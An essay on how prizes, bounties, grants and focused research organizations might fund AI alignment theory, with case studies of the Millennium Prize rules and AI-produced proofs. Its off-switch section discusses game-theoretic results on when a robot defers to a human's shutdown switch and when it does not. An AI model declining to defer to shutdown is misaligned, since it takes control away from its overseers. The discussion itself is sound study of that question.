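# Prizes, bounties and focused research organizations for funding AI alignment theory

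## Why alignment theory is underfunded and how it can be paid for

AI alignment is the work of building AI systems that operate according to people's goals, without unintended or harmful behaviour. This is close to the definition on the funding pages of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. Alignment theory is the mathematical and conceptual part of this work. It studies how AI systems come to have goals and how their builders could make those the intended goals, and it produces mostly definitions, proofs, counterexamples and methods of estimation. The field is small. Shallow Review's *Theory* page, part of an online catalogue of safety research, lists nine agendas, each with four to ten papers. Funders can pay for such work through grants, prizes, bounties or dedicated nonprofit organizations, and the choice depends a good deal on how well anyone can describe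 a mathematical result before it is found.

### Two examples of alignment theory

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act for its owner and an owner who can switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. The robot's objective is whatever is best for its owner, but it is uncertain what that is. If the plan has a 70% chance of being worth 100 to her and a 30% chance of costing her 100, acting at once has an expected value of 40 and switching off has a value of zero. Waiting is worth 70, because an owner who knows her own interests allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so the robot does best to leave the switch alone.

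The theorem shows that, in general, if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the toddler an off switch, since the toddler has no idea when to press it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) weakens the result further with a version of the game in which the human and the robot each know something the other does not. Under the best policy in that version, the robot sometimes does not defer, even to a rational human.

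The other example is estimating how often a network fails. Running it on many random inputs and counting the failures only works if failures aren't too rare. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when the probability of failure is far below 1/*n*, *n* runs almost always produce a count of zero, so one chance in ten billion looks the same as one in a hundred billion billion. Rare failures still matter because an attacker can search for the inputs that cause them.

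Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, have found a way around this for one simple kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of the inputs and use the network's weights to work out how each layer changes it, tracking its average, its spread and some finer features of its shape. They read off the estimate at the last layer, without ever running the network on an input.

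One test used an output above a fixed threshold as a proxy for the failure. With about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%, while sampling did worse at those probabilities than guessing zero. However, the networks were untrained, with random weights, and at eight hidden layers the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling at the width tested. Wu and colleagues do not claim that the method works on trained networks yet.

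### Why firms pay too little

Anyone can use the off-switch theorem, and ARC has put the code for its estimator online. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) already addresses the problem Wu and Hilton posed. Economists call results like these public goods because nobody can keep others from using them and one person's use leaves no less for others.

AI firms may fail to fund a theorem even when it is worth more to them collectively than it costs. Suppose a theorem would be worth 10 to each of ten firms and would cost 30 to prove (the numbers are invented). No firm would pay for it alone, because it would spend 30 to get 10. All ten together would get 100 for 30, a net gain of 70. Four firms could split the cost at 7.5 each and still gain 2.5 each. But the other six would each gain 10 without paying, so every firm would rather be one of the six, and the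 theorem may go unproved while they argue over who pays.

Theory projects also often fail, which makes it harder to get firms to share the cost. If the project has only a 50% chance of producing the result, its expected value to each firm drops to 5. The ten firms together still expect a net gain of 20, but seven of them, rather than four, now have to contribute before the contributors can expect to gain more than they pay.

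The 10 is probably also too low, at least from society's point of view. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares many potential harms from AI to pollution because society, rather than the developer, may bear the costs. A firm will leave those costs out when it estimates what a safety result is worth to it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) raises a similar worry about investors, who may not bear all the costs when one firm's AI agents harm other firms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists underinvestment in safety research among the distortions in the frontier AI industry and attributes it to high upfront costs and large spillovers.

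A firm may underinvest in safety even when it can charge for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. The provider's safety training helps all of them, but the provider recovers only what it can bargain for in access fees, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry. The businesses themselves generally invest more than would maximize the industry's profit. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic output or bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. The provider in this model can refuse access to a business that does not pay, whereas someone who publishes a theorem cannot stop others from using it for free.

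These economic arguments give good reason to expect a funding gap, but nobody seems to know how big it is. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

In other industries, a firm might patent its research or keep it secret. Patents do little to protect alignment theory, because patent law in the United States and Europe excludes mathematics as such. A specific technical process that uses the mathematics may qualify, so someone could perhaps patent one implementation of ARC's estimator. Anyone could still use the reasoning behind it, and nobody could patent the result that an uncertain robot does well to wait.

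The firm could keep a result secret from rivals, but it would still be paying 30 for something worth 10. It could try to sell the secret, but a buyer would want to read the proof before paying and would have no need to pay after reading it. Outsiders also can't check a secret proof, which is bad for a safety argument.

### Why firms pay for some of it anyway

The public-good argument predicts too little funding rather than none, and AI companies do fund some theory. Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, was affiliated with both OpenAI and Berkeley when it came out. More recently, OpenAI announced $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* for the Alignment Project, a UK-led fund for outside researchers. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the fund.

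A company can have selfish reasons to fund this research. Putting its name on good research helps its reputation and may attract mathematicians who would otherwise never apply, and its own models might be the ones that fail. In the example above, if paying for the result also brought one firm 25 worth of reputation and recruits, that firm would pay the whole 30, even though the other nine would benefit too. The *International AI Safety Report* makes a related point about safety in general: a risky release can damage users' trust, so a firm that thinks long-term may spend more on safety than short-term competition alone would lead it to.

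OpenAI describes labs as well placed for work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and wants outside teams to explore theoretical and "blue-sky" ideas that may not fit any one organization's roadmap. This fairly describes where theory ends up. Labs that fund theory to help their reputation and recruitment will do so only until more funding stops bringing in goodwill and applicants, and there is no reason for that amount to match what the results are worth to everyone else.

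### The ordinary grant

The usual remedy is a grant, in which a funder commits money before the work begins, based on a plan and a team, and does not ask the eventual users to pay. The Alignment Project is a good baseline because UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page and related documents describe its terms in detail.

The fund opened in July 2025 with about £15 million and grew to £27 million as more backers joined. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or roughly one in thirteen. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

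Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, gave around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight work in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. That is about a third of the Alignment Project's total. Neither figure is for theory alone, and the Alignment Project had no preference between theoretical and empirical proposals.

UK AISI's *How to apply* page lists five criteria, all of which an application must meet. The proposal must be relevant to alignment, feasible, innovative and "actionable", with clear, usable outputs, and the team and budget must look likely to deliver. In the first round, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked for up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timeline, and 200 on the budget, along with the team's most relevant earlier work. Shortlisted applicants then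 had about four weeks to improve their proposals with an adviser from the institute, and a separate panel assessed the final versions.

A theorist applying for such a grant has to describe a plan but does not have to commit to proving a particular theorem. The feasibility test can still be awkward, because it asks for clearly defined objectives and expected outcomes, and a mathematician who proposes six months of work on a conjecture cannot honestly promise that it is true. The fund accepts research papers as deliverables, so a paper on why an approach failed would seem to qualify.

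The funder carries most of the risk of failure but has some protection. Under the terms in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), it pays monthly in arrears, after milestone reports, so it commits the money before the work starts but pays most of it during the work. If a team cannot finish and has no valid reason, the funder may end the funding or ask for part of it back after a formal review. Recipients keep their intellectual property and give the funder a free worldwide licence to it.

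Grants can pay for alignment theory. ARC's estimator paper acknowledges funding from the Alignment Project, and Stanford's *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Ben Van Roy's project to model mathematically how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system.

They also exclude many PhD students, because the lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host institution. Selection takes track records into account, which disadvantages applicants who don't have one. The funding is also unsteady. The announcement of the 60 awards promised a new round in summer 2026, but the fund's page later described it as closed and "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". UK AISI expects to run other academic grant programmes.

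### Prizes, bounties and dedicated organizations

A prize pays for finished work that judges find best or good enough. The entrants carry the risk. If ten teams each spend three months on a question and one wins, the other nine are paid nothing, which affects who enters. The funder risks little beyond the cost of judging, unless the rules oblige it to pay the best entry however weak it is. It has to set the question, the deadline, who may enter and how the judges will decide in advance, but it can describe a good answer loosely. In 2015, for example, a funder could have offered £50,000 for the best account of why a machine might let people turn it off, without knowing that the answer would be a two-player game. A funder can also reward work that is already public, without announcing a prize first. This is called retroactive funding.

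A bounty is a prize for settling one stated problem. The funder pays only for success, so the solver bears all the risk of failing or of being beaten to the answer. But the funder has to specify much more in advance: the exact problem, what counts as settling it, whether a disproof earns the money, and who checks the proof. A bounty would have suited the off-switch theorem poorly, because the funder would have needed to specify the game, the payoffs and a definition of a rational human, and once those are in place the proof takes only a few lines. Some open questions about ARC's estimator suit a bounty better, such as whether any method of its kind can match sampling on random networks as the number of layers grows without limit.

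A dedicated organization pays for people's time over several years. The most relevant kind here is the focused research organization (FRO), a nonprofit set up to produce a public good, with a full-time team, a fixed lifetime and one defined technical goal. An ordinary research nonprofit has no closing date and can change its goal when the research goes badly. In both cases the funder carries the financial risk, as with a grant, but commits far more money to a single project, while the staff risk some years of their careers. An FRO's founders have to write down milestones and a goal firm enough to hire and budget for. "Extend the estimator from random networks to trained ones" might be a suitable goal, since it would need mathematicians and programmers to work together for a long time, but nobody yet knows what the intermediate steps are.

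## How prizes and bounties affect researchers' choices

A prize or bounty pays only the winner, so it makes sense for a researcher to enter if *pV* + *B* > *C*, where *p* is her chance of winning, *V* is the prize, *B* is the value of the reputation and learning she expects to gain, and *C* is the cost of doing the work.

Suppose a funder offers $50,000 for a result that would take a researcher three months, and she could earn $8,000 a month doing something else (the numbers are invented). She would give up $24,000 to do the work. If money is her only motive and she doesn't mind risk, she needs a 48% chance of winning to break even, since 48% of $50,000 is $24,000. With a bounty, that chance depends on her rivals as well as on the problem. She would have a 48% chance if she were 60% likely to solve the problem and, if she did, 80% likely to be first.

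Most people who work on alignment theory probably have motives besides prize money. If the researcher in this example values the learning and contacts at $10,000 whether she wins or loses, she needs only a 28% chance of winning to make entering worthwhile. Concern for reputation can also discourage entry. *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk* (Wildeford, 2022) is a blog post sceptical of the many prizes then on offer. One commenter on the post wrote that the embarrassment of publishing something really poor outweighed the possible winnings, and that she was more likely to enter when few people would see her entry. Another replied that people with little reputation to lose may see the status as the main reward.

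Some researchers also give up more than others to compete for a prize. A researcher who earns $20,000 a month at an AI company gives up $60,000 for the same three months, so the prize money would not tempt her even if she were certain to win. A professor who keeps her salary gives up only the other papers she would have written.

The economic historian Zorina Khan found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas tended to skip prizes and take out patents, while those with worthless inventions applied for the prizes. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a literature review for the research organization Rethink Priorities, discusses her work. The Wright brothers, for example, refused to enter any contests for five years after their first flight and concentrated on patents and buyers, according to *How Effective are Prizes as Incentives to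 Innovation* (Davis and Davis, 2004). Theorists have no patents to pursue, but well-paid jobs could similarly draw the ablest of them away from prizes.

### Risk and savings

Losing three months' pay hurts more if you have little money to begin with. A common way to model this is to assume that every doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to her. Suppose she spends $8,000 a month, the amount she would otherwise earn. With $200,000 in savings, she needs a 51% chance of winning before she enters, barely more than 48%. With $30,000, she needs 72%, because losing would leave her with $6,000. With $10,000, she runs out of money in the second month and can't enter at any odds unless she borrows or works in the evenings.

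Wildeford lists both problems: people are not risk-neutral about their own finances and should not be, and many lack the money to keep going until the prize arrives. He suggests that funders calculate what an entrant can expect to earn and give promising teams start-up money. With an advance of $12,000, the researcher with $30,000 in the example would need a 38% chance of winning instead of 72%. The funder would lose the advance if she failed, so it would take back part of the risk that the prize had passed to her.

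An open prize may favor researchers who have other income or savings. Entrants don't need an employment contract, so the PhD students whom the Alignment Project could not accept as lead applicants can enter, and a stipend would cover their rent. An independent researcher with neither a stipend nor savings is worse off than under a grant.

Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, conclude from a formal model that the riskier the research, the more of the risk the funder should share, by covering costs in advance or by committing to pay. They see prizes as one way to share risk because they compare them with patents, which earn nothing if nobody buys the product. That comparison doesn't help much with theory, because a theorist's realistic alternative is a grant or a salary, and a prize leaves her with more risk than either.

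### More entrants

Every new entrant lowers everyone else's chance of winning. With ten equally good entrants, a $50,000 prize is worth $5,000 on average to each of them, which pays for less than three weeks of work.

Researchers may work less if a prize contest is open to everyone. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) models a tournament in which researchers compete to find the innovation most valuable to a sponsor, and the winner gets a prize fixed in advance. In this model, each researcher's effort falls as the number of contestants rises, so open entry is not the best policy.

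In a simpler model, each entrant's chance of winning equals her share of the total hours worked. With two entrants and a $50,000 prize, each does best to put in $12,500 worth of time, or about seven weeks. With ten, each puts in $4,500 worth, or about two and a half weeks. The total value of the time put in rises from $25,000 to $45,000, even though each person works less.

A prize that draws ten people who each work for two and a half weeks might suit a funder who wants many short proposals. It is bad for a funder who needs a proof that takes one person three months, since all ten may stop before the hard part. If everyone knows that the proof takes at least three months, most of them should stay out, because the prize can repay the full cost of only two equally good entrants.

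More entrants help when nobody knows which approach will work. If each independently has a 5% chance of finding the key idea, two together have about a 10% chance and ten have about a 40% chance. If each has a 90% chance, two already have a 99% chance, and another eight add almost nothing.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) ran a regression on about 10,000 software contests on one platform. According to Rethink Priorities, they found that limiting the number of competitors made each one try harder but made a particularly good solution less likely. On highly uncertain problems, more competitors raised the contest's overall performance.

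Much of alignment theory is uncertain in this way, which is a point in favour of open entry. The regression may still overstate the case for it, because a software contest usually takes far less time than original mathematics. A theorist who expects forty rivals might be less willing to enter than a programmer would be, because losing would waste a few months of work rather than a weekend.

The backgrounds of the extra people may also matter. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) studied 166 scientific challenges on a platform with more than 12,000 scientists and found that solvers did better when their own field was further from the problem. This gives some reason to hope that a probabilist or a logician will solve an alignment problem. But problems on such a platform are already stated for the solver, whereas an outsider to alignment might spend the first month learning why the question matters and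 what has already failed.

### Duplicated effort

Extra entrants use up research time even when the funder doesn't pay them. Suppose each team has an independent 60% chance of solving a problem and spends $24,000 worth of time on it. A second team raises the chance that somebody solves it from 60% to 84%. A third team spends the same amount of time but adds only about ten percentage points, raising the chance to about 94%. If all three teams try the same method, the later ones add even less.

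In a comment on Wildeford's post, Erich Grunewald guessed that each of the roughly 143 entries to Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prize, a contest for essays on new areas to fund, took 27 hours to write and 1.4 hours to judge, or about two years of full-time work in total. Other commenters did not think this was too much. One argued that most of the value came from having so many different people do the work, which one employee could not have replaced in two years.

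Khan is harsher, arguing that a private sponsor benefits from every competitor's work while paying only the winner, and that society loses whatever the losers spent. She thinks the loss is worst when the goal is so specific to the sponsor that nobody can reuse the work, and she adds that the secrecy of most contests slows the spread of useful information. Rethink Priorities was not convinced that the losers' work is generally wasted, since losers learn from it and can sometimes sell what they built.

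Theorists cannot sell much of their work, but they can publish it, and an account of why a promising approach fails may save other researchers months. A bounty for the first complete proof, however, gives them a reason to delay publishing. A researcher who has proved half of the result would help her rivals by posting that half, so she may keep it to herself until somebody wins. Prizes for partial progress would give her a reason to publish sooner. Wildeford recommends smaller milestone prizes for different reasons, because they reduce entrants' risk and let them learn early whether they have understood what the funder wants.

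### One prize or several

If the funder splits the $50,000 into five prizes of $10,000, each of ten equal entrants has a 50% chance of winning one, up from 10%. Each entrant's average winnings are still $5,000, so the split makes no difference to entrants who are indifferent to risk and is better for those who dislike it. But $10,000 pays for only five or six weeks of work, so a researcher who is motivated by money won't spend three months on a prize that size, even if she is sure to win it. Splitting the prize therefore attracts more people, but to smaller pieces of work.

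*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) contains the best-known theoretical result on splitting prize money. In its model, contestants differ in ability, each knows only her own, and whoever puts in the most effort wins. The organizer wants as much effort as possible. A single first prize is best if each additional hour of work is no harder for a contestant than the last. If each hour is harder than the last, several prizes may be better.

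Hard mathematical thinking probably belongs in the second group, since the sixth hour of a day's work is much more painful than the first. The assumption that the most effort wins is harder to accept, because someone can work on a conjecture for a year and lose to a person who had the right idea with little effort.

*Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) models contests in which luck affects who wins. If luck varies only mildly, giving all the money to the winner produces the most total effort. If luck has "heavy tails", meaning that extreme luck is not very rare, sharing the money produces more. One explanation is that when extreme luck decides first place, another week of work does little to improve anyone's chance of winning. Luck in theoretical research appears to be heavy-tailed, although nobody seems to have measured this.

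Experiments, however, tend to favor a single prize. Rethink Priorities describes a field experiment by Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), a software contest with 184 participants and up to $15,000 in prizes, in which a single prize led to more novel work than several prizes did. Sheremeta, Masters and Cason (2012), listed in KEI's *Annotated Bibliography of Articles and Books on Innovation Prizes*, compared a single prize with one divided in proportion to performance and found that participants consistently worked harder for the single prize.

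Using an online experiment and data from 260 contests on an innovation platform, Hofstetter and colleagues (2017) also found that a single prize did better than several, but only when they considered each contest alone. When one contest followed another, people who had won nothing in the first put less effort into the second and produced less innovative work. This matters a lot in a field as small as alignment theory, where most of the likely entrants to a contest are people who lost the previous one. A funder who plans to run several contests therefore has a good reason to pay more than one person in each.

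### What the funder has to know

Wright compared patents, prizes and research contracts in *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983). Gallini and Scotchmer's *Intellectual Property* (2002) credits him with the first formal treatment of how the choice among them should depend on who knows what. A patent holder charges more than it costs to supply the invention, so some people who would have benefited go without. A lump-sum prize avoids this, but the funder has to know what the invention is worth, whereas a patent leaves that judgement to inventors and their customers.

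As the previous section explained, most theory can't be patented, so the sponsor has to estimate what a result is worth however it funds the work. Gallini and Scotchmer show that a simple prize works well when only one researcher is qualified and the prize equals the result's value to society, because she then weighs the same costs and benefits that society would. Some narrow questions in alignment may have only one or two qualified people. Setting the right prize is harder, since nobody can estimate the value of the off-switch theorem to within a factor of ten.

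When several researchers are qualified, a simple prize may attract the wrong ones or make them work at the wrong pace. Gallini and Scotchmer report that a mixture of fixed payments and prizes does better. They also point out that ordinary grants already work a bit like this mixture, because a scientist who took the money and did nothing would struggle to get the next grant.

No simple prize combines what different researchers know. In Gallini and Scotchmer's example, one firm could do a project cheaply but is pessimistic about its value, while another is optimistic but has high costs. Neither invests, although the first would if it knew what the second knows. The same could happen with a bounty for proving a conjecture. One researcher, Ana, might work fast but think the conjecture is hopeless. Another, Ben, might have a lemma that makes it look easy but need a year to finish the proof. Ben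 has no reason to tell Ana about the lemma if she could then collect the money alone, so the bounty might go unclaimed.

The researcher also has to trust the funder. Gallini and Scotchmer warn that funders can easily invent reasons for withholding a prize, and Khan found that the early prize-giving institutions she studied never awarded most of the prizes they offered. Wildeford describes a milder problem, in which an entrant does good work but the judges assess it in a way she didn't expect. If she thinks the chance of that is one in five, her chance of winning falls from 48% to 38%, and she should not enter.

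A promise to pay the best entry whatever happens removes part of this worry. Such a promise is also one attraction of the tournament in Taylor's model, which is meant for research that no court could check against a contract. The judges only have to decide which entry is best, without putting an absolute value on any of them. According to Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, paying workers by rank can be as efficient as paying them by output, provided they don't mind risk.

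### Whether prizes produce more research

There is little evidence on how prizes affect researchers' choices. Rethink Priorities found only one study that tried to establish whether prizes announced in advance cause more innovation. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) studied the annual competitions of the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939, which had about 15,000 entries and nearly 2,000 awards. The society gave out medals and more than £1 million in prize money. The prizes raised the number of patents, and in one version of the analysis each additional medal was associated with an 8% increase.

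Rethink Priorities trusts the direction of this effect but doubts that it applies much to modern prizes. It probably applies even less to theory. A plough maker could sell more ploughs by advertising a medal, so the medal was worth money to him in a way it would not be to a mathematician. Patents are also a poor measure for a field whose main results nobody can patent.

Prizes for past achievements have better evidence behind them, drawn from science. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied 405 scientific prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They compared the topics of the winning work with non-winning topics that had similar past growth. Over the next five to ten years, the winning topics had 40% more publications and 37% more scientists moving into them. Committees may pick topics that were about to grow quickly anyway, and matching on past growth can't completely rule that out.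 Still, the result suggests that retroactive funding could draw people to a neglected theoretical question, even though it arrives too late to motivate the original work.

It is less clear how much the money matters. Rethink Priorities' review *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* found only a weak relationship between the size of a cash prize and the amount of innovation, and concluded that prestige is the stronger incentive. A new prize in a small field can't easily rely on prestige, because it carries little if hiring committees haven't heard of it. Replying to a comment on the review, one of its authors agreed that money might matter more for small, unglamorous prizes, which the review did not focus on.

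Making a prize prestigious also costs money. Jim English, an expert interviewed by the consultancy McKinsey, said that a sponsor might expect to spend $60,000 or $75,000 a year on a $50,000 prize, but that publicity and administration could bring the annual total to $500,000 or more.

Advocates of prizes often point out that entrants together spend more than the prize is worth. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight drew at least $100 million in private money. Rethink Priorities guesses that a typical large prize draws two to ten times its value, though it did not check the underlying figures. Much of that money came from companies and rich people who wanted to be associated with something spectacular. Expensive hardware also drives teams out. Bhushan (2010) interviewed teams that had dropped out of a $10 million contest to build efficient cars, and KEI uses the interviews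 to illustrate the limits of small prizes.

Entrants in a theory contest avoid most of these capital costs because they need little more than a computer and time, but they are also unlikely to find sponsors. If ten people each spend three months competing for the $50,000 prize, their work is worth $240,000 in total, and the other $190,000 comes out of their savings or their universities' budgets.

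## Specifying a theoretical result before it exists

Researchers can only decide whether to spend three months on a prize if they know what the funder will pay for, so the funder has to write a specification. A good specification makes clear what counts as a solution, lets someone check an entry with much less work than it took to produce, and ensures that any entry that passes is worth having.

A call to "explain how to make AI trustworthy" is unclear because entrants could interpret it in many ways. A call for a training method whose models still behave well after twenty years of use is clearer, but checking whether an entry succeeded would take twenty years.

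It is harder to notice in advance that a worthless entry could meet the terms. Suppose a funder offers $50,000 for a rule for choosing actions, with a proof that a robot following the rule never stops its owner from switching it off. An entrant submits the rule "do nothing", with a one-line proof that a robot that never acts can't stop its owner. The entry clearly meets the terms and takes a minute to check, so the funder pays $50,000 for a useless rule.

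The funder could also require the robot to do something useful, but a robot that makes one cup of tea and then stays still forever would meet that requirement. To exclude it, the funder would have to define useful work and decide how much of it to give up for safety, which is a large part of what the funder hoped to learn from the entrants.

### Contracts that leave things out

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't cover something that later matters, usually because nobody thought of it or because describing every case would have cost too much. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) argued that it matters who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, because this affects how much each side invests beforehand.

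A researcher who spends three months working toward a prize can't get that time back. If the funder decides doubtful cases, she may worry that it will reject good work. If the funder must follow the literal wording of the prize, it may have to pay for a result that meets the wording but not its purpose.

Suppose that one in four entries that win under the literal wording is useless (the numbers are invented). A $50,000 prize then costs the funder about $66,700 per useful result. The funder can avoid that waste by keeping the right to refuse useless entries, but entrants who fear a 20% chance of an unfair refusal need a $62,500 prize to expect the same reward. Discretion is still slightly cheaper, even if the funder always pays for good work. If entrants fear a 30% chance, the prize has to rise to about $71,400, and the literal wording is cheaper. A little-known funder may therefore do better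 with literal terms, while one with a record of fair decisions can keep its discretion.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied a different problem, in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well. If pay depends on the measured tasks, the worker spends less time on the others. In the standard example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which tests measure badly. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus even when the employer can measure one task perfectly, provided workers put some effort into the other tasks without a bonus.

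A theorist who goes after a bounty is in a similar position. The bounty pays her only for the proof, not for explaining why it works or writing up the approaches that failed. If she finishes with four weeks to spare, she could start on the next bounty instead of doing that work. Her reputation gives her some reason to explain the proof anyway, but a funder that cares about understanding as much as about the answer has a reason to prefer a salary, a grant or a panel that can reward good explanations.

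### The rules of the Millennium Prizes

Mathematical results are the easiest to specify in advance, because mathematicians mostly agree on definitions and on what a proof is. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, named seven famous unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. Its current rules, *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, date from 2018.

Clay takes no direct submissions. An author has to publish a complete solution in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or in another outlet that Clay approves. At least two years must then pass, during which other mathematicians have to examine the solution and come to accept it. Clay judges their acceptance by the papers, conferences and awards that discuss the solution. If Clay thinks the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least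 two experts in the area, and then decides. Checking costs Clay little because other mathematicians do most of it for free.

The rules also cover conjectures that turn out to be false. For P versus NP and Navier–Stokes, an answer in either direction can win. For the other problems, Clay may award the prize for a counterexample that effectively settles the problem. If the problem survives after rewording or the removal of a special case, Clay may instead give a small award from other funds. A funder could apply the same rule to the robot that does nothing, paying a small award to the person who exposed the gap and keeping the $50,000 on offer for the reworded problem.

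Even with problems this precise, Clay kept broad discretion. It alone decides whether a solution is complete and whether mathematicians have accepted the solution. Its decisions are final, it gives authors no explanation, and it normally keeps its deliberations private for 50 years. A less respected funder would probably struggle to attract entrants on these terms.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

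The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid change over time. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, for example because its velocity grows without limit in finite time, which mathematicians call "blowup".

The mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, in 2000. He accepts a proof of any one of four claims.

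| Claim | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting flow has a solution that stays smooth forever |
| B | Space, in a pattern that repeats in every direction | None | The same as A |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Allowed, if smooth | Some starting flow and force have no solution that stays smooth forever |
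| D | Space, in a pattern that repeats in every direction | Allowed, if smooth | The same as C |

Fefferman offers four options to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". A and C could both be true, because A is false only if some flow breaks down with no outside force, while C allows a force designed to cause the breakdown. An erratum adds the missing condition that the pressure in the repeating versions must repeat in the same pattern as the flow.

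On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of blowup. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it using a model that the public cannot access. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved both C and D. It also reports that the agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

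The fluid in OpenAI's paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, starts from rest, so an outside force causes all its motion. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) that most specialists had been thinking about the problem without such a force. On 17 September, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. Luis Silvestre, a specialist, told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but the most important problem is not.

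The official statement made clear what counts, and Lean made the steps of the proof easy to check. The statement did less to ensure that a passing solution was the one people wanted. OpenAI's result is still worth far more than the robot that does nothing, since mathematicians had failed for decades to prove any of the four claims. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach of building a special force, points out that every fluid we know of is under some outside force. But Fefferman could have ruled out this solution by setting the force to zero in claims C and D, though that would have made the prize harder to win. Clay's rule about small awards for exposing a gap doesn't help, because it excludes Navier–Stokes.

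### Where OpenAI's claim stands

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize. Its first response, *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), called the problem "apparently" settled and the evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". On 4 December, Clay's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) referred to "claims" that the problem was settled and said the principles behind the rules remained valid. Even if a qualifying journal had published OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, Clay could not award the prize before September 2028.

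OpenAI says it will not try to win the prize, according to Mint. That may not matter much, since nobody applies for a Millennium Prize and Clay decides which solutions to consider. Clay would also have to decide who deserves the credit. Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent years on the approach that OpenAI's proof completed, and the rules allow Clay to include earlier contributors in an award. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was working on related equations, accused OpenAI of copying his unusual approach. OpenAI denied having any access to his work, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

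The rules do not mention AI. Clay's president, Martin Bridson, said they date from "a pre-AI era", according to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He was talking about another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed to have proved in November with the company's AI model, Claude. The rules are an ordinary incomplete contract, and Clay's broad discretion still lets it reach a decision.

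Lean only confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. Somebody still has to check that this statement is the real problem, as the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* explains. For the Riemann hypothesis, two organizations from the Lean community certified both the statement and the proof within a day, although the proof is about 17 million lines long. People have not yet verified OpenAI's proof with the same confidence, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which cites the BBC.

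A newer paper, which Alpöge and Buckmaster posted on 20 November, claims blowup with no outside force and may answer the question that specialists had in mind. If the proof is right, the result should also count under Clay's statement, because C and D allow a force of zero. When the Hindustan Times reported on the claim in *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, nobody outside the team had checked it, and the team had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depended on.

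OpenAI's proof also supports Holmström and Milgrom's worry. According to *AI реши задача на 90 години*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, experts think the 166-page manuscript is technically correct, but it is very hard to learn from. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the paper was not written for people and that mathematicians have so far learned little from it. The Straits Times reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the top award in mathematics, signed a letter in September that called problem-solving only a "tool and proxy" for understanding.

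Until recently, a mathematics funder could pay for a proof and expect to get an understanding of it as well, because other people had to follow a proof before they would accept it. With computer checking, a proof can be accepted without anyone understanding it. Clay's rules still give authors a reason to explain their work, because a solution has to win general acceptance as well as be correct. A bounty that paid automatically once Lean accepted a proof would give them no such reason.

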